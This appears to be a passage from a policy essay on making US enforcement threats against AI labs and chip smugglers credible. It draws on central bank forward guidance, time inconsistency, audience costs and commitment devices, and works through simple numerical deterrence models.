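Economists have also had trouble explaining why guidance does not do more. Standard models predict effects at least ten times as large as conventional forecasts do, according to Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review*, a gap known as the forward guidance puzzle. In those models, people believe every announcement, and a rate cut promised for several years ahead affects their spending today as much as an immediate one. *Forward Guidance*, by Mitman, Hagedorn and colleagues, uses a model in which households cannot insure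 themselves against every risk, and finds that a promise to keep rates low for a few extra quarters has only trivial effects. *The Limits of Forward Guidance* attributes the weakness to beliefs, finding that the Fed has little power over expectations at long horizons. Anyone who assumes that people fully believe a threatened penalty is likely to overestimate its effect, as the standard models do with guidance, especially if the penalty is years away.

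### Dates, conditions and open-ended wording

Between 2008 and 2012 the Fed tried open-ended wording, then a date, then conditions. In December 2008 it said low rates were likely "for some time", and in March 2009 "for an extended period". This wording was too vague for anyone to show that the Fed had broken it, or to learn much from it. In August 2011, over three dissenting votes, the committee said low rates were likely "at least through mid-2013", and the following January it moved the date to late 2014. In December 2012 it switched to conditions. Rates would stay near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, the Fed expected inflation one to two years ahead to be no more than 2.5%, and long-term inflation expectations remained stable.

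Whether a central bank ties low interest rates to a date or to an economic condition matters when its forecast is wrong. If the economy recovers a year early, a bank that named a date must break its promise or keep rates too low, while a bank that named an unemployment rate can raise rates as soon as unemployment falls that far. Evans had proposed such a rule, with thresholds of 7% for unemployment and 3% for inflation. In the 2012 paper's model, it could limit the inflation from an unexpectedly fast recovery, provided people believed it. Investors can also follow the monthly unemployment figures and revise their expectations without further guidance from the bank.

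Angeletos and Sastry suggest that when interest rates have been at zero for a long time, central banks should stop talking about rates and talk about unemployment instead. People make mistakes when they reason about how everyone else will respond to a policy, and a bank can limit the effects of those mistakes by stating the outcome it wants.

The Fed used its thresholds to indicate when it would not raise rates, but not when it would. In March 2014, with unemployment close to 6.5%, it dropped that figure from its statement. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

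In August 2013, with unemployment at 7.8%, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* estimated that this would take about 750,000 more jobs. The bank attached three "knockouts" that would cancel the guidance. According to its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), one applied if the committee thought inflation would more likely than not be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months. The others covered a loss of public confidence in the inflation target and a threat to financial stability.

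Carney, the Bank of England's governor, stressed that a knockout would only prompt the committee to reconsider and would not trigger a rate rise. Yet in a November 2013 survey quoted in the bank's minutes (Bank of England, 2013), most forecasters expected the first rise within two quarters of the threshold. Unemployment then fell much faster than the bank had forecast and dropped below 7% in early 2014. The bank had already replaced the threshold that February with a vaguer test of spare capacity in the economy, and it did not raise rates until November 2017.

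The Reserve Bank of Australia made the more damaging mistake. In March 2020 it said it would not raise its interest rate until it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. In November 2020 it added that it did not expect to raise the rate for at least three years, and from February 2021 it said "until 2024 at the earliest". It also committed to keeping the yield on government bonds maturing in April 2024 at 0.1%. Inflation then rose, and the bank abandoned the bond target in November 2021 and raised its rate in May 2022.

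In its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, published later in 2022, the Reserve Bank of Australia admitted that the date had drawn attention away from the conditions. Many people took the guidance as a promise that rates would not rise before 2024, and the bank suffered "considerable reputational damage" when it raised them sooner. The board had considered describing the uncertainties more fully, but feared that this would make the message less clear. The conditions were also hard to follow. The governor said that inflation would probably not settle in the target range until wages were growing by more than 3%, and commentators concluded that the bank had a wages target. The review suggests that a simpler condition, which mentioned only inflation and left out words such as "sustainably", would have worked better.

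| Guidance | What it suggested about the first rise | When the bank first raised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, August 2011 | After mid-2013 at the earliest | December 2015 |
| Fed, December 2012 | After unemployment fell to 6.5% (spring 2014) | December 2015 |
| Bank of England, August 2013 | After unemployment fell to 7% (early 2014) | November 2017 |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, February 2021 | 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |

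The American and British banks also misjudged the economy, but they kept their word because they raised rates later than their guidance suggested. The Australian bank raised rates about twenty months early. Its board judged that the conditions for a rise had been met, but few people remembered them.

Investors also react differently to different forms of forward guidance. *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared several countries and found that forward guidance generally makes bond yields respond less to economic news, since investors who trust the guidance have less reason to revise their expectations with every new figure. But guidance that names a date in the near future made yields more sensitive to news. The paper explains this with a model in which investors learn from both market prices and the bank. More exact official information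 makes those prices less informative, so investors can end up less certain overall. Campbell (2019), in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*, urges caution about the result but welcomes the explanation.

### The European Central Bank's unused pledge

In July 2012 investors demanded more than 7% a year to lend to the Spanish government for ten years, partly because they feared that Spain would leave the euro. On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, said that within its mandate the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. In September the bank published terms under which it would buy a country's shorter-term bonds, with no limit set in advance, if the country had accepted conditions from the euro area's rescue fund. By the end of the year Spain's ten-year yield was below 5.5%, although the bank has never bought a bond under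 the scheme. Other steps that governments had taken to calm the crisis may explain part of the fall.

The pledge worked without being used because investors' fear had been self-fulfilling. Investors who expected a break-up sold Spanish bonds, the higher yields made Spain's debts harder to bear, and a break-up became more likely. Once investors believed that a buyer stood ready, they had less reason to sell. They could also see that the European Central Bank was able to keep its pledge, since it creates euros and can't run out of them. They were less sure whether it was willing to and whether the law allowed it. German critics challenged the pledge's legality in court, and the European Court of Justice ruled for the bank in 2015.

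### The case against guidance

Keeping a promise can do harm when conditions change. In September 2020 the Fed said it would hold rates near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it for some time. It later said it would finish winding down its bond purchases before raising rates, and would give ample warning before starting to wind them down. Even after inflation surged, the Fed kept rates near zero until March 2022. According to Brookings, former Fed vice chair Don Kohn and economist Gauti Eggertsson blame the guidance for an unnecessary delay in raising rates.

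Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, has largely abandoned forward guidance. According to Global Finance's *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, the committee dropped it from its June statement as "not well suited to the current policy conjuncture". In his August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said that guidance had been essential in the financial crisis but had "overstayed its welcome". He described a hall of mirrors in which investors look to the Fed for their next trade while the Fed looks to market prices for information about the economy, so neither notices when something changes. He also refused to commit to an explicit rule for how the Fed would respond to new data.

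Investors did not find the quieter Fed easier to read. Fortune (2026) reported that long-dated bonds moved sharply after Warsh's July press conference. The Clark Center's *Clearer communications* attributed this to confusion about how the Fed would react to news, and attributed the better reception of Warsh's August speech to his setting out principles, including a "firm, fixed" inflation target of 2%. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said in Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics* that deciding at the last minute, with no consistent record, was a way of avoiding accountability.

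Both sides would allow a central bank to state a goal. Money and Banking, which shares some of Warsh's worries, argues that guidance should almost always be a conditional forecast and that promises should be reserved for emergencies. It still recommends that the Fed explain in much more detail how it would respond to economic surprises, so that people can react to the data instead of to the officials.

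### Where the comparison with AI enforcement fails

The Fed is fairly easy to predict even when it says nothing. One committee sets the interest rate by vote, even if its members contradict each other in speeches. The law requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and high employment, and the Fed has published a numerical target for inflation, so a trader who reads a bad inflation report can guess how the Fed will respond.

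An AI lab or chip seller can't predict Washington's actions the way investors predict a central bank's. Several agencies hold the relevant powers, and no law gives them a single numerical goal. Officials want to deny China computing power, preserve sales for American companies and protect trade talks, and the priority among these aims changes. A chip seller in 2025 had no published target from which it could have predicted that BIS was about to move the H200 to case-by-case review.

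Washington also lacks a market price that shows how its warnings are interpreted. In July 2003 the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that policy would stay loose for as long as necessary. The Fed's committee could see in the futures market that traders were still betting on a rate rise, so in August it added the phrase about a "considerable period" to its statement to correct them. BIS has no comparable market for the chance that it will list Moonshot. It could look at chip makers' share prices, the street price of smuggled chips or what proxy resellers charge for access to American models, but all of these move for many other reasons. Where the conduct is covert, officials may never learn whether a warning worked.

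The most important difference between forward guidance and AI enforcement threats is that forward guidance promises low rates, while enforcement threats promise punishment. A central bank can keep a promise of zero rates by leaving them alone, but a government that has threatened sanctions has to impose them if the threat is ignored, and accept lost sales, angry allies or a trade dispute. A family that believes the central bank also gains by acting on the promise, for example by taking out a cheap mortgage, whereas a lab that believes a threat has to give something up.

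The ECB's pledge is the closest case to deterrence, because investors backed down and the bank never had to act. But the bank could see Spanish yields and buy as many bonds as it liked. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was certain, and the only question was whether the bank would act. A government threatening distillers or chip smugglers must also persuade them that they will be caught.

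### What an AI enforcer could copy

The most useful part of forward guidance to copy is the stated condition. Officials could say what evidence would lead them to propose an Entity List designation, which body would decide, and how soon it would publish the outcome. For example, the Commerce Department could announce that whenever an American agency finds that a lab has used false accounts to distil a model, the listing committee will vote within 90 days and publish the result. After the first case, a lab could check this announcement against the record, which it can't do when officials say only that a listing is "on the table".

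Conditions also help when a lab expects punishment whether or not it complies. In the earlier example, stopping cut the lab's expected penalty by only 8, less than the 10 it gave up. If a stated condition convinced the lab that its chance of being sanctioned after stopping was 0.02 rather than 0.1, stopping would cut its expected penalty by (0.3 − 0.02) × 40 = 11.2. Stopping would then be worthwhile, even though the expected penalty for continuing would be unchanged.

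The central banks' mistakes suggest how to write such conditions. Outsiders should be able to see whether a condition has been met, which was much easier with the British unemployment rate than with inflation being "sustainably" in range. An agency should also say what follows when a condition is met, since most forecasters wrongly took the Bank of England's threshold as a near-trigger. The announcement should include exceptions too. If a trade agreement might lead the president to suspend listings, admitting this weakens the threat, but officials lose more if companies find out later that the threat was conditional.

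Dates need more care. An agency can safely announce when a rule takes effect, because it makes that decision itself. The timing of a punishment depends on investigations and politics, and the Australian case shows that people may remember a predicted date and forget the conditions attached to it.

AI labs can evade a numerical threshold in a way that has no counterpart in central banking. No one keeps unemployment just above 7% to avoid a rate rise, but a lab that knows the government will act at 10,000 false accounts can stop at 9,000. Numerical thresholds therefore suit conduct that governments want to limit, such as the volume of licensed exports. For conduct they want to end, governments would do better to base the condition on the act itself, such as any use of false accounts, and not disclose how they detect it.

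## Making a threat costly to abandon

After a lab breaks a rule, the government that threatened it must decide again whether to act. Suppose the lab in the earlier example has covertly copied an American model, causing the government a loss of 8. Sanctions would cause a further loss of 6 through trade fallout and recover only 2 of the original loss, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Punishing the lab would leave the government 4 worse off than doing nothing, so it lets the matter go. The lab can predict this, so it ignores the threat even if the officials who made it were sincere.

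Now suppose the government would lose 5 by dropping the threat, perhaps because Congress would attack it or other labs would conclude that copying was safe. It would lose only 4 by enforcing, so it would enforce. The lab foresees this. If it puts its chance of being caught at 0.5, its expected penalty is 20, more than the 10 it would gain, so it doesn't copy. The government then avoids both losses.

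### Time inconsistency

The government in the first case has a time inconsistency problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. One of its examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they build houses and the government then builds the dams.

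Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society does best if everyone may copy it, but few people would invent anything if they expected that. Governments avoid this problem by setting the length of patents in law beforehand. Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected, so a government is always tempted to create a little more inflation than it announced. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

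Kydland and Prescott blame the lack of any mechanism that would make future policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do today. The officials in these examples are neither foolish nor short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising the problem was, because it arises even in a society of identical households.

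Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress might pass rules that took effect only after two years. With that delay, legislators can't use a rule to solve an immediate problem. By contrast, BIS can change American chip controls at once with an interim final rule.

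### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in the 1950s, when the United States was threatening nuclear war over attacks on its allies. Carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, so an enemy might reasonably doubt it. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), Schelling argued that a state should make backing down impossible or very damaging, leaving itself little choice. A state could stake its reputation on a treaty, for example, or station a few soldiers where an attack would kill them and draw their country into the war.

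An AI enforcer could do something similar on a much smaller scale. The commerce secretary could publicly promise Congress that the listing committee would vote within 90 days of any finding against a lab. Letting a case drop would then break a promise that legislators could quote back to the secretary.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this method, which he called tying hands, from sinking costs. A leader who ties hands is penalised only after backing down, while one who sinks costs bears them at the start whatever happens next, as when a country mobilises troops. In AI enforcement, hiring a team of chip-smuggling investigators would be a sunk cost.

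Suppose the government spends 5 on investigators to show that it is serious. If scaring the lab off is worth 8 to the government, it would spend the 5 even if it never meant to sanction anyone, so the spending doesn't convince the lab. It would have to spend more than 8, which only a government that suffered more from the copying would do. A loss of 5 that the government suffers only if it backs down works better, because it changes what the government will choose later. Fearon concluded that leaders generally do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. In his model, they never bluff with either kind of signal.

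A government that has tied its hands may still back down if enforcing would harm it more than expected. With a penalty of 5 for backing down and 2 to recover by enforcing, it enforces only if the trade fallout is below 7. Suppose the lab thinks the fallout will be 6 with a probability of 0.7 and 12 with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because a summit is approaching. It then puts p at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is above the 0.25 needed to deter it. If the probabilities are reversed, p is 0.15 and the lab copies. A threat can therefore stop deterring the lab shortly before trade talks, even if the government hasn't withdrawn it.

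CSET applies these costly signals and two more kinds to AI. Its examples mostly concern how governments and companies show that they will develop AI responsibly, but each kind of signal has a counterpart in enforcement.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | A possible enforcement signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Public commitments to test AI models | A promise to vote on a listing within 90 days |
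| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Testing facilities, licensing requirements | Hiring chip investigators |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Tools that account for chip use in data centres | Yearly inspections of licensed chips abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can earn some back | Investment in more interpretable models | A stockpile of minerals that China might withhold |

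The stockpile resembles a bomb shelter, which costs money to build but reduces the harm from a war. If the stockpile cut the trade fallout from 6 to 1, the government would gain 1 by punishing the lab and would not need the threat of embarrassment to make it act. CSET also warns that some signals hurt their sender more than it intended. For instance, an American government that stresses democratic values in AI may offend partners that do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy.

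### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

In the example, the government loses 5 if it backs down. In politics, much of that loss would have to be an audience cost, the loss a leader suffers after publicly making a threat and not carrying it out. Fearon introduced the term in 1994 and argued that audience costs help democracies make believable threats.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the president either stayed out or made a threat and then backed down. They disapproved more of the president who backed down, and disapproval grew with the level of escalation. The effect appeared across a wide range of conditions.

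Even if backing down has a cost, that cost may be too small to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war. In the running example, a cost of 5 for backing down works because enforcing costs 4, but a cost of 3 would change nothing. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war.

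Leaders can also limit the support they lose for abandoning a threat by justifying the retreat. In 2012 the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who justified a retreat by citing new information lost much less support. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* compared a president who threatens force and stays out with one who promises to stay out and then goes in. Both lost support, but the one who abandoned a threat lost more, partly because people treated new information differently in the two cases. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a survey experiment about Donald Trump by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, supporters of both parties punished empty threats, but calling the retreat good for America reduced the loss of support.

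Officials can easily find excuses for abandoning an AI enforcement threat, because much of the evidence is secret. An official could say that intelligence now shows a lab's resellers were responsible, and almost nobody outside the government could check.

The surveys closest to AI enforcement concern trade, and they give the theory less support. In *Trade Rage*, Clark reports that Americans punished a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices. Sanctions on a Chinese lab whose free models American startups use might produce a similar reaction, since those startups would welcome the government backing down.

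In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough for backing down to be obvious, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Voters also worried about national honour whether or not a leader had made a threat, and authoritarian opponents did not see the domestic penalty that was supposed to convince them. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, all with a public that was already hawkish.

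Snyder and Borghard also list the excuses leaders use, and officials enforcing AI rules could use most of them. They could argue the lab's conduct was not the kind they had threatened to punish, or that Beijing had made up for it with concessions elsewhere. They could fine a minor reseller and say they had carried out the threat, or promise to act later.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. He argued that audience costs can work only if the opponent understands that the leader would find it hard to back down, and he found that opponents tended to ignore such commitments. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev replied that part of this criticism was misdirected, because the theory does not claim that democracies are better than other governments at creating audience costs.

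The theory's defenders have a stronger reply, which Snyder and Borghard acknowledge. If audience costs are high, sensible leaders will not bluff, so historians will rarely see leaders incur them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to avoid this problem by estimating each country's costs from a model of its disputes. It finds that a free press and rules for removing the executive affect these costs, and that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes but discourage others from doing so.

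The evidence suggests that a vague threat of AI enforcement on social media creates almost no audience cost. A specific threat might create one if an audience wanted the government to carry it out and could see whether it had. In Washington that audience is more likely to be Congress than the general public, since many members of both parties favour a hard line on Chinese technology. But those members would object to leniency even without a threat, so an official gains little credibility by making one.

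### Promises to hold back

A lab that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to stop copying, so an effective threat also needs an assurance that the lab will avoid sanctions if it stops. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the hardest version of this problem. If the United States developed far more powerful AI than its rivals, how could it convince them that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival? Without such an assurance, a frightened rival might attack first.

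In their model of tying hands, the United States promises restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack before the American advantage arrives. An aggressive American government would gain V by using its advantage and pay m for breaking its promise. It would use the advantage if V − m were above zero, so the promise holds only if

m ≥ V

When m is that large, aggressive and peaceful governments make the same promise and both keep it. The rival never learns which kind it faces, but it does not need to. In the running example, the penalty of 5 has the same effect, since it makes even a reluctant government enforce.

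Sunk costs fail in the restraint model, as they did with the investigators, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from being trusted. It will therefore always accept those costs to look peaceful.

Patell and Guest add two difficulties that the usual models of signalling leave out. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that later becomes far more powerful (the power shift problem). Leaders and their aims also change, so an accurate signal about today's government may be wrong about the next one (the type shift problem). Milder forms of both problems affect AI enforcement. If China gained control of another mineral that American factories need, the cost of sanctions could rise from 6 to 12 and exceed any embarrassment over backing down. An election could also bring in officials who see no reason to be embarrassed.

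Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to promise restraint credibly if rivals were certain that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. A credible promise would be easier if rivals were unsure, because the United States would then only have to reduce their fear. Assuring a single lab should be easier still, because far less is at stake. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a promise of leniency towards a Chinese lab has the same weakness. American exporters get a firmer assurance when they settle with BIS, because they pay a penalty and the bureau closes the case. A similar written agreement might reassure a foreign lab more than a speech would.

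### Devices open to an AI enforcer

If embarrassment alone is a weak restraint, a government can strengthen it with institutions. These differ mainly in which decision they bind.

| Device | What it binds | How officials escape |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in a statute | When officials must decide | They miss it, or decide to do nothing |
| Mandatory sanctions | The penalty after a formal finding | They delay the finding, or the president grants a waiver |
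| Published criteria | The reasons officials can give | They interpret the criteria loosely or rewrite them |
| Congressional review of licences | Decisions to allow sales | The president vetoes the objection |
| Dedicated budget | The capacity to detect violations | They move staff or let the money lapse |
| Automatic penalty | What happens if nobody acts | They dispute the trigger or switch it off |
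| Allied agreement | Several governments at once | They rely on flexible wording |

**Statutes.** A deadline in law can fail if the executive declines to enforce it. A law passed in April 2024 banned the video app TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and allowed one extension of up to 90 days. On 20 January President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later renewed the order several times.

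Even when sanctions are mandatory, a government can delay them by putting off the formal finding that triggers them. A 2017 US law required the president to sanction buyers who made significant purchases from Russia's arms industry. Turkey received Russian air defence missiles in July 2019, but Washington did not impose the sanctions until December 2020, because the law set no deadline for the finding. The distillation bill before Congress would address part of this gap by requiring officials to identify offending firms and vote on listing them.

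Officials can also avoid carrying out a threat by defining its terms narrowly. Patell and Guest describe how American presidents have avoided the law that requires them to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities". If Congress required sanctions for "industrial-scale" distillation, officials could avoid imposing them by finding that a lab had distilled on a smaller scale.

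Most American sanctions laws also let the president waive a penalty on grounds of national interest. A waiver can still help credibility if the president has to sign it and explain it to Congress, because officials then have to make a public decision that opponents can attack. Without the law, a government can drop a case by doing nothing, and nobody may notice.

**Published criteria and congressional review.** Criteria bind officials only if outsiders can compare them with what officials do. BIS published its conditions for selling H200 chips to China, but licence applications are normally confidential, and companies can rarely challenge BIS's decisions in court because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. On 19 November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used a power in the export control law to publish information about Nvidia's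 and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Such releases let outsiders check BIS's decisions against its criteria, and the prospect of another one may make officials more careful.

A power to block individual licences would go further, but the closest precedent is weak. Congress can pass a resolution to stop a large arms sale, but the president can veto it. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

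A ban written into law removes the licensing decision. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other makers from selling Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so to reject the ban a president would have to veto military funding with it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing had already protested in July, when lawmakers first moved to put the measures into the bill.

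Both review and a ban work only against leniency in licensing. Neither can make BIS investigate a smuggler.

**Budgets.** Money for investigators can deter without any new threat. If more investigators raise the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.8, p rises from 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) to 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4), and the company that broke the rule before now complies, even though the government is no more determined. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes a related point about mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. In Slantchev's model a government can sometimes bluff this way, so labs have reason to watch how many cases the investigators bring. Congress sets most agency budgets yearly, so a lab planning several years ahead can't count on the investigators still being there.

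**Automatic penalties** take effect unless a government acts to stop them. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

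A chip licence could work the same way. BIS could make each licence expire after six months unless the buyer passed an inspection, so a seller would lose the market even if BIS were distracted or reluctant to act. The danger is that a false alarm could trigger the penalty. Patell and Guest see no easy answer, because an override that prevents mistakes also lets officials avoid imposing the penalty.

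An allied government that has restricted its own companies' sales will complain loudly if Washington relaxes the same rule, which makes backing down harder. But governments usually leave themselves room to back out of agreements. Martin (2010) argues in *International Institutions* that international institutions create only weak commitments, though joining one can still be a costly signal. Reiter finds that every military alliance since 1945 has included wording flexible enough to let members stay out of a war without violating the treaty. An export agreement that lets each country decide its own licences would leave members similar flexibility.

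### The price of commitment

Governments have good reasons to avoid binding themselves. Reiter argues that, contrary to what Schelling's followers believed, states almost never tie their hands over war, because they fear having to fight the wrong war. He does not extend the claim to other fields, where leaders would weigh credibility against flexibility differently. A mistaken listing does far less harm than a mistaken war, so AI enforcement should leave more room for commitment.

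Whether a commitment is worth making still depends on how often labs would defy it. Without a commitment, the lab copies and the government loses 8. With one, assuming the government catches every violation, it loses 12 if the lab copies anyway, the original 8 plus 4 from enforcing. The commitment is worth making if labs would defy it less than two-thirds of the time. If the trade fallout is 12 instead of 6, the government loses 18 each time a lab defies it, and the limit falls to four-ninths. A threat that deters most labs can therefore leave the government worse off if the rest would force it into a trade war.

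A binding threat also removes the bargaining leverage that Just Security's proposal for optional sanctions was meant to preserve. But if a president trades a penalty away, other companies learn that Beijing may be able to negotiate their penalties away too.

Rules can also be wrong, and a binding one is harder to correct. When the Trump administration decided that the AI Diffusion Rule was a mistake, BIS could announce that it would not enforce the rule. If Congress had written the same limits into law, repealing them would have taken another act of Congress. Technical thresholds can also become outdated. Blackwell chips may no longer be near the frontier when an 18-month ban ends, which is a good reason to give such bans an end date.

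A government could give up less by committing only to decide whether to punish. The 90-day promise does this, because it requires a vote but not a listing. Officials could still clear a lab they had wrongly accused, or spare one for the sake of a trade deal, but they would have to admit it. They might lose only 3 by admitting it, though, which is less than the 4 they would lose by enforcing.

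## The enforcement record behind the words

Officials who threaten a lab can usually back down without much embarrassment, so a careful listener looks at what the government did after earlier threats. Every case a government pursues or drops is an enforcement signal, whether or not officials intend it.

### Learning from an abandoned threat

Suppose a lab thinks the government is one of two types. A tough government carries out 90% of its threats and a soft one carries out 10%. The lab gives each type a probability of 0.5, so its estimate that the government will carry out its next threat is

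0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The government then threatens another company and does nothing. A tough government would back down one time in ten and a soft one nine times in ten, so the lab now thinks a soft government nine times as likely as a tough one. The chance that the government is tough falls to 0.1, and the lab's estimate falls to

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

That is below 0.25, the level at which the company in the earlier $10 million example complies. If the government is certain to discover a violation, the lab would have complied before the abandoned threat but not after it.

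| What the lab has seen | Chance that the government is tough | Expected enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One threat carried out | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| One threat abandoned | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Two threats abandoned | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| One abandoned, then one carried out | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On these numbers, enforcing one threat restores the credibility lost by abandoning one. But at 0.18 the lab no longer complies, so in practice the government has to punish real violations, and accept the trade fallout, before anyone believes it again.

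The lab learns less from an abandoned threat if a tough government might also have abandoned it. Suppose that just before a summit a tough government would enforce only 40% of the time and a soft one 10%. If the threat lapses then, the chance that the government is tough falls only to 40%, and the lab should expect enforcement 42% of the time after the summit. A believable excuse therefore protects a government's credibility as well as its leader's popularity, but it can't protect that credibility for long if there is always another summit coming.

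Washington has also made few threats against AI companies, so each one has a large effect on its record. By contrast, if a tax agency had followed up 50 of its last 100 warnings, one more lapse would lower the rate only from 0.50 to 0.495, and a taxpayer who judged the agency by that rate would barely react.

### What fines and warnings did in other fields

Researchers have measured this kind of learning where regulators handle many similar cases. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about inspections whose fines reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A workplace fined $41,000 has usually behaved much like one fined $39,000, so luck largely determined which of them got the publicity. Johnson compared later inspections of other workplaces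 in the same industry near workplaces on either side of the cutoff. Within five kilometres, a press release reduced violations by 73%, as much as 210 extra OSHA inspections would have.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) found a similar effect from fines in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the one that was, presumably because they had all revised their opinion of the regulator. Enforcement measures that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

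Warnings sent before any violation have a more mixed record. In 1995 Minnesota's tax authority told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001) compared them with taxpayers who got no letter. Low- and middle-income recipients paid more tax than they had the year before, especially if they had business or farm income that was easy to hide. But high-income taxpayers who got the letter reported sharply less tax than those who did not. One explanation is that wealthy taxpayers with good advisers treated the coming audit as a negotiation and reported a low figure as their opening offer.

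Threats between states are closer to the problem of a foreign lab. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson (2013) examined American threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. A threatened country was more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on another country that resisted, and less likely if the United States had recently backed down. This is weaker evidence than the Minnesota letters, because the United States chose whom to threaten. A count of unfulfilled threats would be misleading, because sometimes sanctions were not imposed because the target had already conceded. In the main database of sanctions cases, which covers 1945 to 2005, sanctions were never imposed in roughly four cases in ten.

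The spillover from one company's punishment to its competitors probably carries over to AI, because there are few frontier labs and large chip sellers and they watch one another closely. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Paper mills had to report their own discharges, so the regulator usually knew about violations, and the mills learned from a fine mainly whether it would act. There are no such reports for smuggled chips or false accounts. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mainly trying to avoid trouble with their own workers, but a Beijing lab that copies an American model need not expect complaints from its staff. Like Minnesota's richest taxpayers, large AI companies also have lawyers and bargaining power, and some may respond to a warning by hiring better advisers.

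### What BIS can discover

BIS can punish only the violations it discovers. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That wide range suggests how little outsiders know about the smuggling. BIS then had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia.

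Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, writes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly investigates violations after they happen. American intelligence agencies can trace shell companies and smuggling routes, but BIS gets their findings piecemeal, through emails, calls and one-off reports. Chung, a former intelligence officer, thinks even ten analysts on loan from those agencies would make a real difference. A conflict within the Commerce Department also weakens BIS's response to the violations it finds. The department has to promote American exports as well as control them, and officials on the promotion side regularly object to broad restrictions.

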